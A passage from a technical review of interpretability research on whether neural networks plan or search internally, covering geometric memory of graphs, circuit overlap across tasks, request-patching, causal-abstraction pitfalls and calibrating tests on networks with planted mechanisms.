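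On stars of up to 50,000 nodes, a transformer and Mamba both predicted the first node on unseen arms with up to 100% accuracy. Some arms were ten links long, so a model that had stored the links as a lookup table would have needed ten successive lookups in a single pass. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models failed to learn this kind of chain.

The embeddings suggest an easier method. In embedding space, the end node of each arm was closer to the first node of its own arm than to the first nodes of other arms. If the embeddings of all the nodes in an arm point in roughly the same direction, the model can compare the end node's embedding with those of the first nodes and pick the best match. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the embeddings, so that training could not arrange them this way, models failed to learn the task.

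This arrangement would also make a probe's results misleading. The end of an arm resembles the arm's first node even in the token embeddings, so a probe could decode the first step from the goal before the network has processed the question. Testing the same probe on the embeddings would reveal this.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues' success seems to conflict with *ALPINE*, where models couldn't join routes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect the training data explains the difference, because the *ALPINE* models saw only routes, while their own also memorized individual links. But Khona and colleagues trained models on routes, and those models could join pieces of them into longer ones, so the data format may not be the whole explanation.

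### When training produces a geometry

Nobody knows why models arrange facts this way, as Noroozizadeh and colleagues acknowledge in their paper's title. The geometry appeared even when they trained models only on single links, so it does not require route questions that force a model to learn distances. After further training on the first-node question, the models answered it with high accuracy on unseen arms.

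They also tested whether a lookup table was too large for the models or too hard to learn. The models could store the links as a table, and on tiny graphs they learned one within two training steps, while the geometry took about 100. For sparse graphs like stars and rings, the table is also at most about twice as complex as the geometry by their measures. Training still moved the models from the table to the geometry.

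A much simpler network with only an embedding layer gives a partial explanation. When trained on the links of small graphs, it learned the graph's slowly varying eigenvectors, even though it had more than enough room to store all the eigenvectors. On a ring, it learned a two-dimensional embedding, like the hexagon. Its geometry was tidier than a transformer's, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that a transformer mixes this geometry with some lookup. They leave open which parts of a graph a deep model stores in each way, and how the graph and the training settings affect the mix.

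*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why geometry might sometimes be the more compact option. A model can memorize relations among N subjects with embeddings whose size grows only logarithmically with N, if the positions of the embeddings encode the structure of the relations. This may help more with facts that share a lot of structure than with a sparse graph whose links can't be predicted from one another.

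These results don't show when a model would instead learn to search a stored map link by link. Putting the map in the prompt favours stepwise methods such as backward chaining and path merging in some models, but Cohen and colleagues' model built a geometry from its prompt. Their model had two layers, while the model that climbed trees had six, and they suggest studying how depth affects the algorithm a model learns.

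### Which signatures a stored geometry passes

A geometric model can pass the test on held-out pairs. It should also pass a test that edits the goal, because replacing the goal's vector changes every comparison that uses it.

A geometric model should be identifiable by its computation, because it makes one comparison per move no matter how far away the goal is. Khona and colleagues' reduced model used a single layer. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, longer paths were not reliably harder, and accuracy on paths of three, four and more nodes rose together during training.

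A geometric model can still do worse on large maps, but for a different reason. On a ring of n towns, the inner products for the two directions differ by

2 × sin(angle between current town and goal) × sin(360°/n).

For the six towns, with the goal two steps away, this is 1.5. On a ring of 100 towns, with the goal a quarter of the way round, it is only 0.13, so a small error in the embeddings can reverse the choice. Accuracy falls even though the model does no more computation. An experimenter who saw only this drop might conclude that the model was searching and had too few layers to finish.

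Removing a link, a form of transition revaluation, is a more direct test. Suppose the road between towns 2 and 3 closes. The only route from 1 to 3 is now 1 → 6 → 5 → 4 → 3. The table shows the inner product of each possible next town with town 3.

| Next town | Stored ring | Same embeddings after the closure | New embeddings computed without the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.93 |
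| 6 | −1 | −1 | −0.25 |

With the old embeddings, the traveller still heads for town 2. The last column uses the slowest eigenvector of the new map, which puts the towns on a line in the order 3, 4, 5, 6, 1, 2, with values 0.97, 0.71, 0.26, −0.26, −0.71 and −0.97. This gives the right choice, but closing one road has changed the embeddings of all six towns.

Telling the network about the closure is again the hard part. If the experimenter only blocks the move from 2 to 3, the prompt doesn't include the reason the traveller turned back, and even a network that searches may return to town 2. If the experimenter edits the weights, a geometric model may have no separate entry for that road to remove, which is why Noroozizadeh and colleagues expect such a memory to be difficult to edit. It would be fairer to train the network on prompts that announce closures, then test it on roads that were never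 closed in training. A good score would show that it can combine new information with its stored map, though it could have learned to adjust its distances instead of searching.

When the map is in the prompt, the experimenter can delete a link from it. Ma and Sojoudi's look-ahead construction, for example, builds all its longer paths from the links listed in the prompt.

### Detours in Manhattan

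The closest test to removing a link from a stored map forces the network off its chosen route but leaves all the links in place. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, whose map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Given a pickup point and a destination, the models chose legal turns nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. But their performance broke down when the researchers introduced detours, and a map reconstructed from their outputs contained impossible streets. The researchers concluded that the models had not recovered the real map.

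In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the model trained on random walks. For 99.6% of intersections, the model's current position was at least 90% decodable. To test whether the model had learned the streets, the researchers injected the activation pattern for an intersection, gave the model a move, and checked which intersection's pattern grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%.

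The model chooses among legal turns using what the researchers call a goal compass, a circular pattern in the activations that encodes the direction from the taxi to its destination. When they set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi followed that direction for 12 moves, with a median deviation of about 18 degrees. When they ablated the compass, the turns stayed legal but the model became much worse at reaching distant destinations.

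The compass is a goal representation that an experimenter can edit, and it works for any destination on the map, but it is a heuristic. According to the researchers, the model scores each turn by whether it is legal and heads towards the destination, without working out where several turns would lead. The model's knowledge of the streets helps it keep track of where the taxi is. Heading towards the destination usually works on a street grid, so a better test would be a cul-de-sac that points straight at the destination, which a search would avoid but the compass alone would not.

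Beckmann and colleagues traced the detour failures mainly to the model losing track of the taxi's location. Three quarters of the time, the test replaced the model's move with the legal move the model gave the lowest probability, and the model then made an illegal move in 25.6% of rides. A single forced move was no more disruptive than an ordinary one, but together the forced moves produced long rides that were still far from their destination, which training almost never included. The signal for the current intersection weakened, and patterns for other intersections interfered with it. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference made the model's moves legal much more often.

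The detour result is therefore weak evidence for or against search. A network that searched could fail the test if it lost track of its position, and a network with reliable stored distances could pass without searching, because every street is still open and it can compare its options again from wherever the detour leaves it.

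## Testing whether one planning mechanism serves many tasks

The Manhattan model can head for any intersection, but it was trained only on taxi rides, so it can't show whether a planning mechanism would also work on other tasks. If a network has one general search, unrelated problems that require planning should depend on the same components, and a goal representation taken from one problem should also work in another. A network that relies on cached policies or heuristics need not show either result, since it could learn a separate set for each task.

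### The protocol

Suppose a language model reads a list of links between names such as Ash, Birch and Cole. In the road task the names are towns, and the model must name the first town on a route. In the message task they are people, and the model must say whom to tell first so that a message reaches a given person. The experimenter finds the circuit for the road task, usually by patching components one at a time and keeping those with the largest effects, then ablates that circuit and measures the model's performance on the message task.

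Two comparisons are necessary. Ablating an equal number of random components shows how much harm any ablation of that size does. A control task that uses the same lists but needs no planning, such as asking whether a road joins Ash and Birch, shows whether the circuit merely reads links. These invented results would favour a shared planner:

| Components ablated | Road task | Message task | Is there a road? |
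|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% | 95% |
| 60 from the road circuit | 31% | 35% | 93% |
| 60 at random | 89% | 86% | 95% |

If the last column also fell sharply, the circuit would probably be reading the list. If the message task stayed near 88%, the model would have separate circuitry for it. The experimenter should also ablate the message circuit and measure the road task, because one task may use all of the other's components plus additional ones.

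In the last step, the experimenter transplants a goal by copying the activations that represent the destination Cole from a road prompt into a message prompt addressed to Birch. If both tasks share one search, the model should then name the first person on the way to Cole. Two separate searches that read goals in the same format would produce the same result, so the transplant can't replace the ablation.

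*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* describes a complementary measure, which keeps a circuit and disables the rest. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) calls it functional overlap and scales it as

F(A, B) / F(A, A).

Here F(A, B) is how well the model does task A when only the circuit found for task B processes the input normally. Every other connection carries activations from a corrupted input. If the road circuit preserves 0.8 of the model's performance on roads and the message circuit preserves 0.6 of it, the ratio F(roads, messages)/F(roads, roads) is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Structural overlap is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

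### Carrying a request to another prompt

Researchers have used the transplant more than any other part of this protocol, though mostly with questions in place of goals. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) built 15 retrieval tasks, including questions about stories, translation and computer code. Each prompt combines a context with a request. For example, one prompt tells a story set in Valencia and asks for the city, and another tells a different story and asks for the main character.

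Variengien and Winsor gave a model two prompts, each with a story and a question. In a procedure they call request-patching, they copied the residual stream at the last token of the first prompt into the run on the second, one layer at a time. In Pythia-2.8B, copying before layer 13 changed nothing, and copying after layer 27 made the model give the first prompt's answer. Around layers 15 and 16, the model instead answered the first question about the second story, as accurately as it normally answers questions. The residual stream at these layers therefore represents a request that the model can apply to a different context.

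The experiments covered 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the correct token for the transplanted request reached at least 70% of its usual probability. However, both prompts in each pair came from the same task, so the experiments did not test moving a request from a story to a piece of code, for instance. In one set of question-answering prompts, the transplant also worked between prompts with the question before the story and prompts with the question after it.

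Request-patching can also undo a change of request that someone has inserted into the prompt. Variengien and Winsor added text that caused Pythia-12B to name the wrong city, which reduced its accuracy to 15.5%. Copying the request from a single trusted prompt raised accuracy to 97.5%. This is a small example of resetting a model's goal, although the task was only to find a word.

Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, located more precisely where a model represents the request. An attention head selects information from earlier tokens by comparing a vector called a query with a vector at each of them. The researchers gave Llama-70B, Meta's open model, a list of items and asked it to find the fruit. They then copied the queries of 79 heads, less than 2% of the total, into a prompt that listed other items and asked for the vehicle. The model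 named the fruit in the new list 86% of the time.

The same heads worked 84% of the time for professions, such as finding the actor in a list of people, 50% for nationalities, and only 4% for finding a word that rhymes. Copying the queries still succeeded 80% of the time when the original list contained no fruit, so the heads carry the condition, not the answer. Adding together the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" made the model pick an item that satisfied either one in 65% of cases.

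To see whether other tasks use these heads, Sen Sharma and colleagues repeated the search on six tasks. Four required selecting an item, one required counting the matching items, and one required checking whether any existed. Heads found for one selection task generally worked on the others at 70% or more, except those found for the multiple-choice version. Selection heads failed on counting, but counting heads partly worked for selection, so testing in only one direction would have been misleading.

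A much wider set of uses appears in an experiment on Anthropic's Claude models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for representations of words that a model might say but hasn't yet said. For each word, they found the direction in a layer's activations that tends to make the model say it, now or later, averaged over a thousand texts. They then exchanged two words in the activations h by computing

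c = V⁺h and h′ = h + V(swap(c) − c),

where V holds the directions for the two words, V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, and c says how much of each direction is present. Everything outside those two directions stays the same.

One such edit, from France to China, made the model answer for China on prompts about France's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the intended answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials (40%). Doubling the strength of the edit raised this to 101 (53%). The edits worked best for countries and worst for number words, and failures were concentrated where the original concept had been only weakly present in these directions.

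This experiment shows that many computations can use the same representation, but each could still have its own lookup for capitals, languages or continents. Gurnee and colleagues also found computations that ignore the shared representation. While the model read a Spanish passage, they changed "Spanish" to "French" in that representation. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. Editing a goal in this format might likewise change what a model reports about its goal without changing its well-practised behaviour.

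### Whether the same components do the work

Moving a representation shows little about the mechanism that acts on it. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the circuits GPT-2 Medium uses for two tasks. In the first, the model reads that Matthew and Robert had fun at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and it should complete the sentence with "Matthew". In the second, it reads a list of three coloured objects and names the colour of one.

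Both circuits detect a repeated word and use it to decide which earlier word to copy. When Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads for each task, the two circuits contained 32 different heads in total and shared 25 of them (78%). Two random sets of the same sizes would share about two heads. The researchers also examined a task that requires a plausible end year for an event, and four of its 18 components (22%) were in the colour circuit. That percentage leaves out the components found only in the colour circuit. Counted the same way as the 78%, the overlap would be about 10%.

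The researchers also intervened on the shared parts. In the task with names, three heads direct later heads away from the repeated name. In the colour task, these heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours, and the model was right only 49.6% of the time. The researchers then forced the three heads to attend to the two wrong colours, along with a fourth head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

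The gain in accuracy isn't surprising, since the edit identifies the wrong answers for the network. The later heads' response is more informative. They paid less attention to the wrong options, as they do in the task with names, so the link between the two groups of heads works in both tasks. However, the researchers picked the colour task because it seemed to need a similar strategy, so the 78% figure doesn't show how common such reuse is.

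Sen Sharma and colleagues tested whether the heads found for each task were necessary for it. They took prompts that the model answered correctly, ablated those heads and measured accuracy on the task, using random heads as a control.

| Task | Heads ablated | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select one item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Select by multiple choice | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
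| Select the first match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Select the last match | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Check whether a match exists | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

The selection tasks clearly need their attention heads, but counting and checking mostly don't, so the model must do those another way. It also has two ways to select an item. If the question comes before the list, the model can mark matching items as it reads and look up the mark at the end, so copying queries between such prompts has almost no effect. A network could similarly have two ways to plan, and an experimenter who tested only one prompt format would find only one of the two.

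Gurnee and colleagues came closer to testing many tasks with a single ablation, measuring its effect on 14 tasks. At each position in a band of layers, they removed the ten most active word directions, except those for words the model was about to output. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But on analogies, translation, sonnets and questions that require two facts, it fell well below a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The ablation hurt its performance on maths problems much less when it could write out its reasoning.

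These results support a shared working memory much more than a shared planner, even though they look like what one mechanism serving many tasks would produce. The ablation removes information that passes between computations, wherever those computations happen, so it would also harm a model with a separate mechanism for each task, as long as those mechanisms received their inputs in the same format. The ablation also harmed performance on summaries and trivia questions, neither of which obviously requires planning.

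### When overlap misleads

The amount of overlap depends on how many components the experimenter keeps. If two circuits are random and each contains a fraction f of a large network, their expected structural overlap is about

f / (2 − f).

If overlap is the number of components two circuits share divided by the number in either, two random circuits would overlap by about 1% when each contains 2% of the network, and by 33% when each contains half. An overlap of 40% would therefore be far above chance in the first case but only slightly above it in the second. Merullo and colleagues describe measuring overlap as an unsolved problem, since there is no firm rule for what belongs in a circuit.

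Overlap also depends on what the experimenter counts as a component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that the circuits for six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B shared 17 components, 14 of them whole MLP blocks. A block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can share it while relying on entirely different neurons. The shared components may also include some that most tasks need, such as those that recognise words or prepare the output.

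Arithmetic shows how much detail a coarse circuit can hide. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama3-8B on problems such as "226 − 68 =". A circuit of a few attention heads and most of the MLPs accounted for 96% of the model's performance, averaged over addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. At this level, the model might seem to use a single mechanism for all four operations.

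Evidence from individual neurons suggests otherwise. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. Many neurons respond to a simple pattern and raise the scores of matching answers. For example, one neuron is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. The researchers classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation as heuristics of this kind. Ablating all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the problems that the heuristic covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and reduced accuracy on other problems by less.

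Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the model neither follows a robust algorithm nor memorises each answer. Their categories are patterns that people can recognise, which may impose some order the network lacks. Llama3-8B also processes each number up to 1,000 as a single token, which makes the usual digit-by-digit methods hard to learn. The finding shows that a circuit supporting several operations can be made of narrow rules, but it doesn't show that models plan with heuristics, because arithmetic isn't planning.

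Two tasks may also share only the parts of the network that read the question or produce the answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges this problem. Both of its tasks ended in yes or no, so the parts they shared might combine evidence or might only process the answer. The road and message tasks both have names as answers, and asking for the number of steps in one of them would remove that similarity.

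Low overlap can be just as misleading, because a transformer's layers don't share weights, so it may contain several copies of one mechanism. In GPT-2 Large, five of the ten most important heads for the task with names were also among the top ten for the colour task, but in the larger GPT-2 XL, none were. Merullo and colleagues still found that five of GPT-2 XL's top ten heads for names played the same roles on the colour task, though they were less important there. An experimenter who ablated one copy of a search might see no effect on a task that uses another copy, and wrongly conclude that the two tasks use different algorithms.

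The overlap between two tasks' circuits is easier to interpret next to a baseline, which is the overlap between circuits found from two halves of one task's data. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined circuits for tasks in which a model grades text. In Gemma-3-12B, the circuits for any two tasks shared about half or more of their components, and the baseline overlap was at least as high. In larger models, which seem to have several equivalent pathways, the strongest connections varied from one half of the data to the other. If two halves of the road data gave circuits that overlap by 60%, an overlap of 55% with the message task would be close to the most we could expect.

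### Retrieval and planning

Most of this evidence concerns retrieval. Request-patching, the filter heads and the colour task all involve finding something in the prompt and reporting it. The 16 kinds of question in the Claude experiment mostly require recalling one stored fact. Gurnee and colleagues also tested two-step questions, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such edits succeeded in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on Haiku 4.5. Answering these questions requires chaining two facts, but not comparing options.

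The paper's one example of planning is a rhyming couplet, in which replacing the intended rhyme "fight" with "light" also changed an earlier word from "coming" to "morning". The model seems to store a planned word in the same format as a remembered animal, but it may still use different circuits for planning and recall.

Hanna and Ameisen studied planning in Qwen-3 models and found similar kinds of mechanism across their tasks, but not one circuit that a model used for all of them. In their account, a model learns to plan on a task when it has enough capacity and the task is common and important enough in training, so its planning abilities are piecemeal. This is good evidence against a single general planner in those models, but only on simple tasks, because models with up to 14 billion parameters struggled with complex ones. A more capable model might combine its separate abilities into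 a general one, or just have more of them.

Evidence about retrieval may not apply to planning. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports that, in one small model, every residual-stream intervention that worked for factual recall failed for planning. This difference may not hold in larger models, since Ma and Rui redirected rhymes by patching the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B.

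Two other 2026 studies concern skills that a planner could use. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) reports a countdown circuit used in several tasks, and *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) links shared circuits to success on arithmetic problems written in different formats. Neither skill involves choosing between plans. The overlapping goal weights in the Craftax agent belonged to two similar kinds of hunting.

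None of these studies applied the full protocol to two planning tasks. A small transformer would be the easiest place to start. Saparov and colleagues trained models to find paths through lists of connections, and through sentences about Alex and invented creatures called wumpuses, but did not look for one circuit that served both. An experimenter could train a single model on both formats, find the attention heads that merge paths in one format, and ablate them while testing the model on each. If the model failed at both but could still report individual links, it would have one path-finding mechanism for both formats. A third task with the same structure, such as putting errands in order, would test whether the mechanism also works on problems outside the model's training.

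## What an intervention can prove about the algorithm inside

Suppose an experimenter ran the full protocol on a language model and every result matched a shared search. Ablating the road circuit ruined the message task, and a goal copied from one prompt redirected the other. These results would show that the model responds to these edits as a search would. The experimenter would still have to rule out any other algorithm that would respond the same way before concluding that the model searches. Causal abstraction, a theory of what it takes for a system to implement an algorithm, makes this problem precise.

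### Matching a network to an algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat the network and the algorithm as two causal models. Each is a set of variables with rules for working out one variable from others, and an intervention replaces a rule with a chosen value. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if there is a map τ from network states to the algorithm's variables, and a map ω from network edits to algorithm edits, such that

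τ(network run with edit i) = algorithm run with edit ω(i)

for every edit i that ω covers. In the stricter version that researchers usually want, each variable of the algorithm also has its own separate part of the network.

One example is a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of items and says whether the pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the items match in both pairs or differ in both pairs. An obvious algorithm computes B₁, whether the first pair matches, and B₂, whether the second pair matches, then checks whether B₁ and B₂ agree.

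A small network adapted from theirs does this for items coded as 0 or 1. Two units hold max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Their sum, p, is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't. Two more units give q for the second pair, and the output is

y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q)),

where y = 0 means yes. For the items 1, 1, 0, 1, p is 0 and q is 1, so y is 0.01 and the answer is no. Now copy the first two units from a run in which the first pair was 1, 0. This makes p equal to 1 and y equal to 0, so the answer becomes yes. Changing B₁ from "match" to "differ" in the algorithm also gives yes, because both pairs now differ. The share of such copies on which the network and the algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

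If the algorithm were a search, its variables would include the goal, the value of each candidate route and the selected route. Copying in a higher value for one candidate should make the network choose it, and copying in a new goal should change all the values.

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own units. Researchers therefore convert the activations into new coordinates with a reversible function, the alignment map, then edit some of the coordinates and convert back. In distributed alignment search, they learn this map by adjusting it until the edits have the effects the algorithm predicts. A network trained on the pairs task matched the algorithm only after a simple rotation of its activations.

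### Maps flexible enough to match anything

Because training rewards the map for agreement, a flexible enough map might produce agreement by itself. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can take any form, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
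- No layer turns two different inputs into the same activations.
- Every layer has some activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps, in order.
- The network already gives the right answers.

The second and third assumptions roughly explain why this works. The activations still contain the whole input, and every output can be produced by some activations. An unrestricted map can therefore recover the input, compute the algorithm's answer after the edit, and supply activations that produce that answer. The network's own method then hardly matters, so a network that searches and a goal-conditioned policy that gives the same routes would both match a search algorithm perfectly.

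The experiments went further than the theorem, because flexible maps also matched the algorithm to networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on naming who receives a gift. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible map, interchange accuracy was 100% even for models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task around step 3,000, but the most flexible map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly from the start of training. A linear map's interchange accuracy roughly followed the model's own accuracy, though it was sometimes higher.

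One reply is to restrict the map. Sutter and colleagues suggest using a linear map if there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly, and otherwise balancing the map's accuracy against its complexity. They also found that a flexible map fitted on one set of names did badly on another.

Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose definition, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues accept that a match under any reversible map counts as implementation in a minimal sense, since someone could use the map to control the network. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict behaviour in new cases, which an arbitrary map is unlikely to do. An experimenter looking for search should therefore fit the map on some destinations and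 layouts, freeze it, and report its accuracy on others. If the map rather than the network computes the plan, accuracy should fall sharply on the new destinations and layouts.

### Several explanations of one network

Restricting the map may still leave several explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit, and 85 gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each as a series of logic gates. The team also tested two candidate algorithms with interchange edits, and both matched perfectly, in a total of 159 different places.

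As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

These results cast more doubt on the criteria than on any particular finding. The count includes any circuit that gives the right answers, and XOR has only four basic inputs, so very different computations can agree on all of them. Route finding gives many more ways to tell algorithms apart. For example, mazes with loops distinguish dead-end filling from a search for the shortest route. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer explanations when one network had to compute several functions, up to about four. This suggests that a network trained on many goals may be easier to interpret unambiguously, although they tested only logic gates.

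They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict and control a network can use any explanation that lets them do both. For retargeting, this is reasonable as long as the rival explanations agree about the new goals, which nobody has tested yet.

### Pathways that normal operation never uses

An edit can also change the output by activating a dormant pathway, one that has no role in the network's ordinary behaviour. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching part of the activations can do this while changing the output as if a feature had changed.

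Suppose a route finder's activations include two numbers, u and v. The first is −1 on trips to Ash and 1 on trips to Cole, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0, but if it were 1, the network would output a route to Cole. An experimenter rewrites the two numbers as a sum, u + v, and a difference, u − v, then copies only the sum from a Cole run into an Ash run. The sum is now 1 and the difference is still −1, so u is 0 and v is 1. The network outputs a route to Cole, which makes the sum look like its goal representation, even though neither u nor v helps choose a route when the network runs normally.

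Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that an explanation isn't wrong just because it uses directions that later layers ignore, and that the method still predicts and controls behaviour. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to redirect this network on familiar maps, but it is weaker support for relying on the edit elsewhere, because nothing in training pushed the dormant pathway to behave sensibly.

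Such edits often take the network outside its normal range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric reason in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If normal activations fill a circle of radius 1, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal. But combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre. For each of three common intervention methods, they found that the distance between the normal and edited distributions was greater than the distance between two samples of normal activations.

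A shift of this kind isn't always harmful. If the next layer multiplies activations h by weights W, and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the shift v has no effect on that layer's output. A shift is harmful if it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour that the experiment doesn't measure. The Heist patches that needed values above the 99.9th percentile are obvious candidates. An experimenter can look for shifts by comparing edited activations with normal ones, at the edited layer and at later layers. When Grant and colleagues learned an alignment map for a 7-billion-parameter language model, they added a penalty for leaving the normal range. The edits stayed closer to normal and worked just as well.

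An intervention can mislead even when it keeps activations within their normal range. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed that a linear map can join a direction that distinguishes inputs to one that the network uses for something else. They trained a map on Pythia-1b so that copying a feminine subject into a sentence with a masculine one made a plural verb more likely. English has no such rule, so a competent model would have no reason to learn one. Similarly, if a route finder's activations happen to record route length, and another direction makes it turn left, a map could join the two and make the network seem to choose by length.

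Their second case tested the plausible hypothesis that Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64 by working out whether to carry a one. If so, replacing its carry information with that from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. A map slightly more flexible than a rotation found two dimensions where copying produced such changes. But deleting those dimensions reduced the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The copied information could also shift answers by amounts other than ten, which a carry would not do.

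*Parasite Features* therefore adds two checks to a successful edit. The first is ablation, although a small drop in performance is not conclusive. The second is to move the activations to every point in the space that the map found and record the output. If the network uses the feature, activations from ordinary inputs should already lie in the regions that produce their own outputs. In the carry case, inputs with and without a carry were clearly separated, but both groups lay in a region where the edit did not change the output. The output changed along a different direction.

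### Searches that the tests miss

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a network doesn't search because an experiment found no sign of it. This can happen when many components contribute to the same choice. Suppose ten attention heads each add 0.5 to the score of the best first step, which leads its rival by 5 points. Removing any one head leaves a lead of 4.5, so the network still picks the same step, but removing all ten would erase the lead. Testing heads one at a time would miss all ten, as it would have missed Ma and Rui's rhyme circuit.

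A decoder can also fail because it targets the wrong kind of plan. *Searching for Searching for Search* points out that a search may work on outcomes, on intermediate points such as the chokepoints of a maze, or on whole groups of options. A network that starts with 64 possible routes and rules out half at each layer would have a single route only after six layers. Before that, a probe for the next town might find nothing definite, even though the network was searching the whole time. The chess decoder that recovered no legible future positions could have failed for a similar reason. Linear probes and maps can also miss stored sequences, because some small recurrent networks store them in a form that no linear map can separate.

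The hardest case is a search that a network approximates with stacked heuristics. According to the post, the steps may not match any search that people would write down and may not have a single consistent objective. The post also describes an attempt to define search in a way that covered every kind, which produced a definition too broad to be useful. A narrower definition gives clearer tests but more false negatives.

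### Calibrating the tests on known networks

A test's error rates are easier to estimate on networks whose algorithm is already known. Tracr, released by DeepMind researchers in 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. InterpBench, from 2024, is a collection of transformers trained to contain known circuits. During training, researchers swapped activations between runs and penalised the network when its output differed from what the intended algorithm would give after the same swap. InterpBench's weights look more like those of an ordinary trained network than compiled weights do.

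An experimenter could use either method to build a search into a network. The network would receive a map and a destination, extend a route from each neighbouring town, and choose the neighbour whose route reached the destination first. The experimenter would know which activations held the destination, the candidates and the choice.

The comparison network needs a planted mechanism too, because a network trained only to imitate the first network's answers might learn to search. The planted mechanism could be a rule that always takes the road whose far end is nearest the destination in a straight line. The two networks should have the same size and succeed about equally often on the test maps, or the tests might detect competence instead of search. Other comparison networks could contain stored forecasts, a geometric memory or dead-end filling. Whoever runs the tests should not know which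 network is which.

How much a pass can prove also depends on the number of networks tested. Suppose 17 of 20 networks with a planted search pass a goal-editing test, and none of 20 networks without search do. The false positive rate could still be as high as 14% (the 95% upper confidence bound), so a pass might multiply the odds of search by only about six. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 networks without search, with no passes.

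None of the studies of planning discussed so far estimated its error rates by testing on planted searches and matched non-searches. The nearest thing is a control with random weights, such as the one Saparov and colleagues used. Sutter and colleagues' random Pythia models show how often a flexible map gives a false positive. But a random network is an easy control because it can't find routes. Planted searches are also imperfect, since a search that someone designed may be tidier than one that training produces. A test that fails to detect a designed search is probably useless, but one that detects it may still miss a learned search.

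### Whether a goal depends on the observer

Calibration assumes there is a fact about whether a network pursues a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement shows only how well the researcher's chosen formal model fits the system.

One definition that Rajcic and Søgaard criticise comes from MacDermott and colleagues. Under this definition, a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that assuming it optimises for that goal predicts its behaviour. Consider a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that contains none. Every path is equally good, so wandering at random is as good as any other behaviour. The mouse scores 0 on the measure, but Rajcic and Søgaard note that 0 is also the highest possible score in that maze. They think such problems are fairly easy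 to fix. For instance, a method by Everitt and colleagues first estimates an agent's capabilities and then measures how fully it uses them.

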